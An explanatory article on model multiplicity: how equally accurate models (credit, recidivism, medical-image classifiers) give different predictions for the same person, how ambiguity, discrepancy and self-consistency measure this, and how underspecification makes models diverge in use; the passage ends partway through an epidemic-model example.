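# Choosing among equally accurate models that decide individual cases differently

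## Why many models can fit the same data equally well

Banks, courts and hospitals use models to predict from a person's records whether that person will default on a loan, reoffend or develop a disease. For most such tasks, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but often give different predictions for the same person. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a lender rejects, although an equally accurate model would have recommended approval.

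Suppose a lender has two credit models, and each correctly classifies 75 of every 100 past applicants. For one new applicant, model A puts the chance of default at 28% and model B puts it at 34%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, so she gets the loan if the lender uses model A but not if it uses model B. Her income, debts and payment history are the same either way, and the lender has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either model.

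### What an accuracy figure measures

The facts that a model takes as input (income, existing debts, missed payments) are its features. The outcome it should predict, here whether the borrower defaulted, is the label. A developer collects past cases with known features and labels and splits them into training data and test data. A learning algorithm fits the model to the training data by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels about as well as they can. The developer then counts the model's mistakes on the test data, which played no part in the fitting. The share of mistakes is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Many models produce a probability or a score, so someone must also set a decision threshold, the cut-off (30% in the example above) that turns it into a yes or a no. The deployer, here the lender, decides which model to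 use on real cases.

Black and colleagues point out that developers can know how accurate a model is only on the labelled cases they have, not on all possible applicants. A test score is therefore an estimate. If a model's true error rate is 25%, about 95% of tests on 1,000 randomly drawn applicants will give a figure between about 22% and 28%. A model with a test error of 25% may well be more accurate on all applicants than one with a test error of 24%.

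Models with equal error rates can also make different errors. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) shows this with a data set of 100 cases in four groups of 25, one group for each combination of two yes/no features. The label is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a cut-off, can get at most three of the four groups right. It can do so in four ways, each with a different group wrong. Four models therefore tie at 75% accuracy, and further testing would not break the tie. Any two of them differ on 50 of the 100 cases, and every case gets a wrong prediction from one of the four.

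As long as a model makes some errors, another model can in principle be just as accurate while making its errors about different people, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). When the prediction concerns a person's future, some error is unavoidable. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) attribute the existence of many equally good models to lost information. Recorded features leave out much of what decides an outcome, so of two borrowers with identical files, one may repay and the other default. This makes the problem noisy, and collecting more cases with the same features won't reduce the noise. The developer also sees only a finite sample of cases, a gap that more and better data can narrow.

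### Breiman's Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew that different models can fit the same data equally well long before banks used machine learning. In their 1989 book on generalized linear models, Peter McCullagh and John Nelder wrote that "Data will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models", and they advised other statisticians to accept this. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, quoted the line with approval and used it to criticize how his own profession worked.

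Breiman criticized the habit of assuming that a simple equation describes how nature produces the data, fitting it, and then drawing conclusions about nature from the result. He asked readers to imagine two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard goodness-of-fit tests, yet they imply different conclusions about what drives the outcome. The tests cannot show which model is right, because they give only a yes or no answer, and with more than a few variables they have so little power to reject a model that many pass. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the equation describes the real mechanism.

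Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different equations, within one class of functions, that have about the same minimum error rate. This is close to the modern definition. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. One of Breiman's examples is choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of a decision tree's training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate.

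This argument was about explanations. In the same article, he claims that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which later researchers dispute. Marx and colleagues observe that many models are now used only to predict, in areas such as lending where the predictions affect people, so conflicting predictions have become a problem too.

### The Rashomon set and its tolerance

Later work turned the observation into a definition. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, say all decision trees up to a certain depth, and write $L(f)$ for the error of a model $f$ and $f^*$ for the best model in the class. For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the Rashomon set is

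$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

that is, every model in the class whose error is at most the best error plus $\varepsilon$. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, compute the error on the training data and let the class be one type of model or a mixture of types.

Other definitions differ in ways that affect how to interpret the numbers. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, compare models against a reference model fixed beforehand, such as a flowchart a hospital already uses. They also distinguish the set based on error in the whole population from its estimate based on a sample. Only the estimate can be observed. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) makes the tolerance proportional, allowing a model at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best model's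 risk. If the best error is 20%, a tolerance of 0.05 admits models with up to 25% error under the additive definition but only 21% under the proportional one.

The number of models that count as equally accurate can depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model to predict default from credit histories that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had released for a competition. Average test accuracy ran from 69.7% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to 73.8% for a two-layer additive risk model. At a tolerance of one percentage point, only the best model and logistic regression qualify. At two points, six of the seven qualify, and at five points all of them do.

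Researchers often just pick a round number for how far a model's accuracy can fall below the best and still count as comparable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fixed 1% as typical of earlier work. Frohnapfel and colleagues use ten percentage points. The best accuracy in their experiment on predicting employment was about 77.6%, so a model at 67.6% still counted as comparable, which many deployers would not accept.

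The alternative is to tie $\varepsilon$ to what the data can distinguish. Marx and colleagues argue that a model that does slightly worse on the training data may turn out to be the best one in use, so the tolerance should be wide enough that the set probably includes that model. Lockfisch and colleagues applied the idea to medical images. For each data set and network design, they trained 50 networks, took the lowest error rate and computed the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. They then searched for the error rate whose own interval starts at that value, and counted any network with a lower error rate than this as tied with the best.

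The number of models that count as equally accurate depends heavily on the size of the test set. For breast ultrasound, with 156 test images, the best network of one design had an error of 9.6%, and networks with errors up to 21.8%, about 12 points higher, counted as tied with it. For OCT scans, with 1,000 test images, the best network of the same design had an error of 9.1%, and the limit for a tie was 13.1%, only 4 points higher. A deployer with a small test set will find that many models seem equally good because the test is too weak to separate them.

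Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that the interval rule is also lenient, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. They therefore also ran McNemar's test, which compares two models case by case. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, the interval rule excluded only two of the 50 networks, whereas McNemar's test left just 12% of the alternatives tied with the network that scored best on the test images. Picking the best of 50 after seeing the scores somewhat exaggerates how good it is. When the comparison was with the first network the team had tuned, 67% stayed tied. For every data set and design, some networks remained statistically indistinguishable from the best. The evidence that ties exist therefore looks solid, but the size of any particular Rashomon set depends partly on the rule that defines it.

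### Different workings, different predictions

Model multiplicity occurs when several models have practically equal accuracy but differ in their workings or their predictions. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that differed only in their workings. Both made the same prediction for every case in the data, but the explanation for one rested on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same individual.

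Models that give different predictions must work differently, but two models can also work differently and agree on every case in a given data set. They will still disagree on some possible input. If the data include no applicant on whom they disagree, nobody will notice the difference until one applies.

The FICO models show how differently models can work. Rudin and colleagues measured how much a model depends on a feature, using a method from Fisher and colleagues. The method scrambles that feature so that it carries no information about the outcome, then divides the model's new error by its old error. A value of 1.00 means the model does not depend on the feature, and 1.18 means scrambling the feature increases the model's error by 18%.

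| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each of the three models relies mainly on a different feature. The share of revolving credit in use is by far the most important input to logistic regression, but it makes no measurable difference to the additive model, which is slightly more accurate. People who had trained only one of these models would have reached confident but quite different conclusions about what predicts default, depending on which model they trained.

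### Where the differences come from

Every decision in building a model can lead to a different model. Black and colleagues list the choice of features, the cases selected for the training data, the model class (trees, linear models, neural networks) and the random numbers that training starts from. Those numbers come from a seed, an arbitrary integer that the developer sets or leaves at its default.

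Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, sort the choices developers make when building a model by how much the developer knows about their effects. Some are intentional, like using a simple model so that people can understand it. Others are conventional, like adopting a network design because it is popular. The choice of random seed is purely arbitrary, but most real choices are a mixture of these types.

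Changing only the random seed can produce substantially different models. The networks of Lockfisch and colleagues differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, yet their accuracy on the breast ultrasound images varied by up to 16%, and the interval rule could not separate any of them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested sources of randomness separately. They trained 100 networks per setup and varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training examples, or only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within a given tolerance, but their predictions conflicted more. Varying the data order or dropout tended to leave more networks within the tolerance, with more consistent predictions. A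 large set of near-tied models therefore need not mean that many people face conflicting predictions.

Changing the training sample matters at least as much as changing a model's settings or random seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so good models should disagree on those cases. They trained 10,000 decision trees with different settings and seeds on one fixed sample of 8,000 cases, and the trees made similar predictions even for the randomly labeled cases. Training only 200 trees, each on 800 cases drawn at random from the same 8,000, revealed most of the disagreement. Developers who look for multiplicity by varying only settings and seeds can therefore miss much of it.

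### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Equally accurate models can also differ in whether they are interpretable, meaning that a person can follow the whole calculation. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that a simple model should fit on an index card or a piece of paper. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues show two models that a loan officer could work through by hand. One is a decision tree with seven end points, and the other is a scorecard that gives points for each of 11 features and converts the total into a risk of default.

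A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, produced afterwards, of why an opaque model gave its output. The FICO competition asked entrants for such explanations; according to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model for these data could be both interpretable and accurate. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. Apicella and colleagues used four attribution methods to compare networks that made the same prediction, and they caution that low agreement between the scores doesn't prove that the networks have different causal mechanisms. Marx and colleagues warn that when two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, their explanations may also contradict each other. A refused applicant who receives an explanation of her score still doesn't learn why the lender used that model.

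A deployer with many good models therefore has to decide how to choose among them, or whether to combine them, when they are equally accurate in testing but may behave differently under new conditions (researchers call this underspecification). A deployer who wants a model that people can follow also needs to know whether it will be less accurate.

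## How many people would get a different decision from an equally accurate model

Even if a lender knows that many models are as accurate as its own, it still has to measure how many applicants the choice of model affects. It can count the applicants who would get a different decision from at least one of these models, or those whose decision would change if it switched to one particular model. It can also estimate how likely two of the models are to agree about a single applicant. These measures can differ widely. In one medical data set, 96% of patients would get a different decision from at least one equally accurate model, while switching to one particular model would change the decision for about 1%.

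### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx and colleagues defined the two counts. Both compare the model the deployer would normally use, here the best model $f^*$, with every other model in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$. For $n$ people with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, ambiguity is

$$A_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f^*(x_i)],$$

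where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A person counts if any model in the set would reverse her prediction, and it may be a different model for each person. Discrepancy puts the maximum outside the sum:

$$D_\varepsilon = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f^*(x_i)].$$

Discrepancy counts only the changes that a single alternative model would produce, so it can never exceed ambiguity. It is the relevant figure for a lender about to replace its model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result depends on which model the lender picked, and Marx and colleagues argue that these people should have a say in the choice and be able to contest their predictions.

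Self-consistency, which Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced, is a probability for one person: the chance that two models drawn at random agree about her. To estimate it, a developer trains $B$ models and counts how many predict no ($B_0$) and how many predict yes ($B_1$). The estimate is

$$\widehat{SC}(x) = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

If 100 models split 90 to 10 about an applicant, her self-consistency is 0.82. If they split evenly, it is just under 0.5, about the lowest possible value. Cooper and colleagues draw from all the models a training procedure returns on different samples of the data, whether or not the models are equally accurate. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, apply the same measure to a set of good models. A high value doesn't mean the prediction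 is right, since all the models may be wrong about the same person.

The measures come apart in the 100-case example from Marx and colleagues, in which four linear classifiers tie at 75% accuracy:

| Features present | Cases | True label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| Second only | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
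| First only | 25 | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes |
| Both | 25 | no | yes (wrong) | no | no | no |

Suppose the deployer uses model a. Switching to model b changes the predictions in the last two rows, which contain 50 cases. Switching to c or d also changes 50, so discrepancy is 50%. Model d differs from a in the first row, c in the second, b in the third and all three in the last. Ambiguity is 100% because every case has at least one model that differs from a. The models split three to one in every row, which gives each case a self-consistency of $1 - \frac{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 1}{4 \cdot 3} = 0.5$.

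### How errors limit discrepancy

When two models give opposite yes/no answers about a case, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree is therefore the sum of their error rates, minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong:

$$\Pr[f(x) \neq f^*(x)] = L(f^*) + L(f) - 2\Pr[\text{both wrong}].$$

The last term only lowers the total, and no model in the Rashomon set has an error above $L(f^*) + \varepsilon$. It follows that

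$$D_\varepsilon \le 2L(f^*) + \varepsilon.$$

In the four-classifier example, the best error is 25% and the tolerance is zero, so the bound is 50%. The example reaches that bound because no two of the four models are wrong about the same case.

High accuracy limits how many decisions can change when a deployer swaps one model for another, but it doesn't limit ambiguity, the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one equally accurate model. Black and colleagues describe a set of models that are each wrong about exactly one case, a different case for each model. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 such models, every model is 99.9% accurate and any two disagree on only two cases. Yet whichever model is deployed, every case would get a different prediction from another model in the set, so ambiguity is 100%.

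### Searching every linear model

A Rashomon set can contain too many models to list. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues instead use mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the classifier's weights and, for each person, a 0 or 1 that records whether the new classifier agrees with the old one. In the search for ambiguity, the 0 or 1 records whether the new classifier is wrong about that person.

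To compute discrepancy, the solver finds the classifier that disagrees with $f^*$ on the most people while keeping its error within the tolerance. To compute ambiguity, it finds, for each person, the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person counts toward ambiguity. In each search, the solver tracks the best solution so far and a limit that no remaining solution can beat, which lets it discard groups of candidates without trying each one. The answer is exact once the best solution's value reaches the limit. If time runs out first, the answer lies between the two.

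Marx and colleagues ran these searches on eight data sets about American defendants and prisoners. They rebalanced each data set so that half the cases were positive, and found that this made little difference to the measures. One data set comes from records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It covers 5,380 people, and the task is to predict rearrest for any crime. The best linear classifier for this data set had an error of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on the test data.

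At a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity 44%. So switching to one slightly less accurate model would change the predictions for about a sixth of the people, and nearly half of all the people would get a different prediction from at least one model in the set. The model that changed the most predictions on the training data also changed 15.1% of the predictions on the test data. The bound would have allowed a discrepancy of 66.4%, but the actual discrepancy was much lower because the two models mostly fail on the same people. By the formula above, both were wrong about roughly 25% of the training cases, around three-quarters of each model's errors.

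Across the eight data sets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, although the best model's training error was always between 31% and 38%. A deployer therefore has to measure ambiguity and can't infer it from the error rate.

The exact searches are slow and work only for linear classifiers. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) replaces the count of agreements with a smoother quantity based on how far each person lies from the classifier's dividing line. This made the search up to four orders of magnitude faster and extended it to some nonlinear models. Because the new quantity is a substitute for the count, the search loses the exact methods' guarantee and may miss some conflicting models.

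### Risk scores

Many deployers use the predicted risk itself as well as a yes/no prediction, for example to set an interest rate. Two models can give identical yes/no answers and still assign very different risks. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, construct an example in which two models perform almost equally well and agree on every yes/no prediction, but one puts a case's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%.

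For scores, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this the deviation threshold, $\delta$. They first find each person's viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set assigns to that person. Ambiguity is then the share of people whose risk can move by at least $\delta$ from the best model's estimate:

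$$A_{\varepsilon,\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| \ge \delta\Big].$$

Discrepancy is again the largest share that a single model can move. To compute the ranges, they retrained a logistic regression many times for each person, each time forcing that person's risk up or down to a set value such as 10% or 90%, and kept the models that still performed well enough. With a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 20 percentage points, they found:

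| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from mammography records | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest, from the COMPAS data | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The two sleep apnea figures are consistent because different models change the predicted risk for different patients. No single model changes it that much for more than 1.2% of patients, so it would take at least 80 models, each affecting a different small group, to reach 95.8%. A clinic that replaced its model would hardly notice a change in its overall results, even though almost every patient would get a very different risk from at least one near-tied model.

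Some people are much more likely than others to get a different prediction from an equally accurate model. Fewer than 10% of people with more than 20 exact duplicates in the data were ambiguous, presumably because changing the prediction for one of them changes it for all the others, which would lower accuracy too much. People with unusual records are less protected in this way. Predictions near 50% were also highly ambiguous in every data set. How much this matters depends on the decision threshold. A rise in predicted risk from 45% to 65% doesn't change the decision of a lender that refuses everyone above 30%.

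Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found large differences in ambiguity between ethnic groups. For rearrest, it was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. In their experiments on artificial data, ambiguity was much higher for a small group whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's, because a model can do worse on a small group with little effect on its overall performance. This may explain the figure for Hispanics if they are a small part of the data.

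Marx and colleagues found a different ordering for yes-or-no predictions of violent rearrest, with 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians receiving conflicting predictions. Cooper and colleagues, using random forests on COMPAS data, found almost no difference in self-consistency by race. These results involve different outcomes, model classes and measures, so they don't refute one another. But a deployer can't assume that the group most at risk in one study will also be most at risk with another model.

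### Retraining networks for medical images

The studies so far deliberately searched for conflicting models. Lockfisch and colleagues instead measured how much networks conflict when a developer merely retrains them from different random starting weights in the last layer. They trained 1,000 networks for the main experiment, covering five kinds of medical image and four network designs, and another 500 to study network size. By their interval rule, 998 of the 1,000 networks tied with the best of the 50 that shared their data set and design.

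Some of the tasks have more than two possible diagnoses, so the team generalised self-consistency. If $n_c$ of $M$ networks choose diagnosis $c$ for an image, the chance that two different networks agree is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

The rescaled score is 1 when all the networks agree and 0 when they are split as evenly as possible. An image is stable only if it scores exactly 1, so it is unstable if even one of 50 networks disagrees with the rest.

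The share of unstable images, meaning those on which at least one network disagreed with the others, ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one design to 50% for breast ultrasound with another. These patients' diagnoses could change with a random number unrelated to them. However, two randomly chosen networks of the second design still agreed on 89.4% of the ultrasound images.

Lockfisch and colleagues then compared a smaller network, with 5.3 million adjustable numbers, with a larger one of the same family that had 19.5 million:

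| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images (points) | Images that switched between stable and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 | 5.4% |
| OCT (eye scans) | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 | 14.3% |
| Chest X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 | 30.8% |

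With the larger network, many more images became stable for the two kinds of image on which it was clearly more accurate, but stability hardly changed for the other three. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that network size affects stability through its effect on accuracy. Five comparisons within one family of networks are fairly weak evidence for this, and on abdominal CT accuracy rose slightly while stability fell slightly. The overall figures for chest X-rays barely moved, but about one image in twenty switched between stable and unstable (last column), which matters to individual patients.

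The same networks can identify the doubtful cases. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten of them into a group that gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and otherwise abstained and left the image to a doctor. For OCT scans and one network design, two single networks agreed on 94.6% of images. Of the images that a group of ten diagnosed, a second group of ten confirmed 96.2%. This figure is cautious because it counts an image as unconfirmed if the second group abstained. Cooper and colleagues also built an ensemble that abstains when self-consistency is low.

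The groups were also more accurate on the images they diagnosed, but larger groups diagnosed fewer images. For two of the four designs on breast ultrasound, the confirmed share was lower for groups of ten than for single networks. Unanimity does not catch errors that every network makes, and there were a number of these on the chest X-rays. A deployer who treats agreement as proof of correctness would accept those errors.

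### Why targeted searches find more conflict than retraining

Marx and colleagues tested how much disagreement between models an ordinary developer would notice by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, varying only how strongly the fitting procedure penalised large weights. These models had an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact search gave 44% and 17% at the same tolerance.

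One reason is that the maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over part of it. The 1,100 models are also unrepresentative of the full set. Each minimises a similar objective, so they cluster together, whereas the exact search reaches the edges of the Rashomon set and builds a separate model to reverse each person's prediction. Many of those models are ones that no developer would produce by accident.

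Ambiguity also gives a rare conflict the same weight as a common one. If one model in 10,000 would reverse an applicant's prediction, she counts fully towards ambiguity, but her self-consistency is 0.9998. Adding models to the set can never lower ambiguity, but it can raise or lower average self-consistency. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that forecast series such as electricity use. On most of its data sets, almost every forecast value had at least one pair of near-optimal models that disagreed substantially about it, but any one pair disagreed that much about only about half of the values. Singh and Castillo studied Catalonia's prisons and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more than they would in the theoretical worst case.

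Retraining does not always give reassuring results. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 or so of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions were close to coin flips. Random forests are more flexible than linear classifiers, and resampling the data alters a model more than changing a penalty does. An exact search is guaranteed to find at least as much ambiguity as retraining only when both cover the same class of models at the same tolerance.

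Retraining under realistic conditions is the better way to estimate how much a deployer's decisions will shift at the next routine update. But a deployer needs to search the whole set of comparable models before it can claim that none would have treated an applicant differently. Marx and colleagues warn that an informal pool of models can reveal conflicts but can't certify that there are none.

### Whether better accuracy reduces disagreement

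The bound on discrepancy suggests that a deployer can reduce disagreement by making its model more accurate. Some experiments on neural networks also suggest this. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) finds that when two networks differ only in the randomness of their training, the share of cases on which they disagree nearly equals their error rate. This result depends on the networks being well calibrated as a group, meaning that when 70% of them choose an answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

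Lockfisch and colleagues cite this result, but the disagreement between their own networks often falls well short of it. On OCT scans, networks of one design had an average error of 11.7% but disagreed on only 5.4% of images. They all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, which may be why they shared so many errors.

Black and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can come with more disagreement among models. They split a model's error by cause into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. They define bias and variance using the majority vote that many models, trained by the same procedure, would give on each case. Bias is the share of cases on which the majority differs from the best possible predictor. Variance is how often a single model differs from the majority.

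Only variance involves disagreement between the models. If a share $q$ of them opposes the majority about some applicant, two models drawn at random disagree about her with probability $2q(1-q)$. Since $q$ is at most one half, this lies between $q$ and $2q$. Averaged over all applicants, disagreement is therefore at least the variance and at most twice the variance. (Black and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, with half the variance as the lower limit.)

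On a task without noise, disagreement between models can rise as their accuracy improves. A rigid procedure, such as fitting a straight line, might return models that are all wrong about the same 20% of people, so they never disagree. A flexible procedure might return models whose majority is always right, while each model has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about any given person. Two of these models disagree about 18% of people, which is still within the limit of twice the error.

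More flexible models can also disagree less. In the four-classifier example, a decision tree that checks both features gets all 100 cases right, so with a tolerance of zero the disagreement disappears. The linear models disagreed because none of them could represent the correct rule, and each misclassified a different group. The larger networks of Lockfisch and colleagues were also both more accurate and more stable on two kinds of image. They present this as contrary to Black and colleagues, but the theorem shows only that disagreement *can* rise when a procedure reduces bias and increases variance. Both sizes of network were already very flexible, and the extra capacity may have reduced variance as well. The experiment also varied only the last layer's starting weights, so it did not measure how much the networks would change with a different sample of patients.

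When outcomes are noisy, models can have high error rates and still rarely disagree. Suppose that for every combination of features, the more likely outcome has a probability of at least 60%. A model that predicts the less likely outcome for some applicants raises its error on them by at least 20 percentage points. If its overall error is only two points above the minimum, it can do this for at most 10% of applicants, and two such models can disagree about at most 20%. Black and colleagues prove more generally that as models approach the best possible predictor, their disagreement goes to zero, even if that predictor is often wrong. They think models in practice are still far enough from this limit that they could disagree often. The argument also fails for applicants whose chances are close to 50–50, since either prediction is then about equally good.

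Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, give a condition that a developer can check without knowing the best possible predictor. It applies to numerical predictions, such as risks, and measures error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome (MSE). For any two models,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1 - f_2)^2\big] = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big),$$

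where $\bar f$ is the average of the two models' predictions. If averaging them would hardly reduce the error, they must already be close to each other. For a method that trains $k$ models and combines them, the expected squared difference between two independent runs is at most four times the improvement from doubling $k$. Eaton and colleagues prove related results for boosting, for neural networks of growing size and for regression trees of growing depth, provided that training gets close to the lowest error possible at that size. Once extra size stops reducing the error, independently trained models nearly agree, however high the remaining error is.

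Two runs that nearly agree about a risk can still lead to different decisions. If doubling $k$ would reduce the squared error by 0.001, their estimates can differ by about six percentage points on a typical applicant. A gap of that size, between 28% and 34%, decided whether the applicant at the lender with a 30% cut-off got her loan.

Models can disagree even more if the deployer accepts any model whose error is close to the minimum. For example, if one model adds ten percentage points to every prediction of the best possible risk model and another subtracts ten, each has a squared error only 0.01 above the minimum, but their predictions differ by 20 points for everyone.

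## Models that match in testing and diverge in use

Ambiguity and discrepancy measure how much equally accurate models disagree about people like those in the test data. The cases often change once a model is in use, such as when a clinic buys a new camera or a lender expands into another region. Models with the same test score may then differ in accuracy as well as in their individual predictions, and no one can tell from the score which will do better.

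D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, blame many failures of deployed models on underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in new conditions. Even with the same type of model, data and settings, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed may determine how the deployed model behaves.

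### Predictive multiplicity and structural failure

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give an example from image recognition. In most collections of photographs, birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. One model may learn to recognise the shape of a bird while another learns to recognise leaves and sky. Both will label nearly all the test photographs correctly, but they will label a bird in a street differently. The data do not show whether the label refers to the animal or to its surroundings. Teney and colleagues call this missing information the underspecification gap.

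Predictive multiplicity is a different problem because it concerns ordinary cases. The two bird models might have zero discrepancy, agreeing on every test photograph, and still disagree about most birds in streets. Models can also disagree during testing. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, further on a specific task (fine-tuning) with five different seeds. On a set of yes/no reading questions, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but two of the models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Those two models might still be equally accurate on some new kind of text.

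In a structural failure, a model must rely on a misleading feature to get the best score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. It improved predictions on the test data, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the photographs don't show. But a model that helps with the diagnosis has to work before any doctor has marked the lesion.

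Retraining helps to tell the two failures apart. Every model that scores best on the ink data will use the ink, and forcing a model to ignore it will lower test accuracy somewhat. When the procedure is underspecified, retrained models fail to different degrees. One of the tied models may already behave correctly, in which case the developer can require that behaviour without losing test accuracy.

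Teney and colleagues also propose measuring how underspecified a task is. Their measure is the share of a model class taken up by the largest subset of models that all fit the data well but disagree with one another on nearly every case in new conditions. This definition can't be applied literally to yes/no predictions, because at least two of any three models must agree about each case. In practice, they count how many models they can train that fit the data while relying on different features.

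### One growth rate, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues show the problem in a standard model of epidemics, which is simple enough to solve by hand. It divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the recovered ($R$). The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people that one infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious:

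$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the second equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

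Suppose one disease has a transmission rate of 1.25 a day and an infectious period of one day, and another has a rate of 0.35 a day and an infectious period of ten days. Both grow at the same daily rate, because $1.25 - 1 = 0.25$ and $0.35 - 0.1 = 0.25$. In a city of a million people, ten infections with either disease would become about 330 after two weeks.

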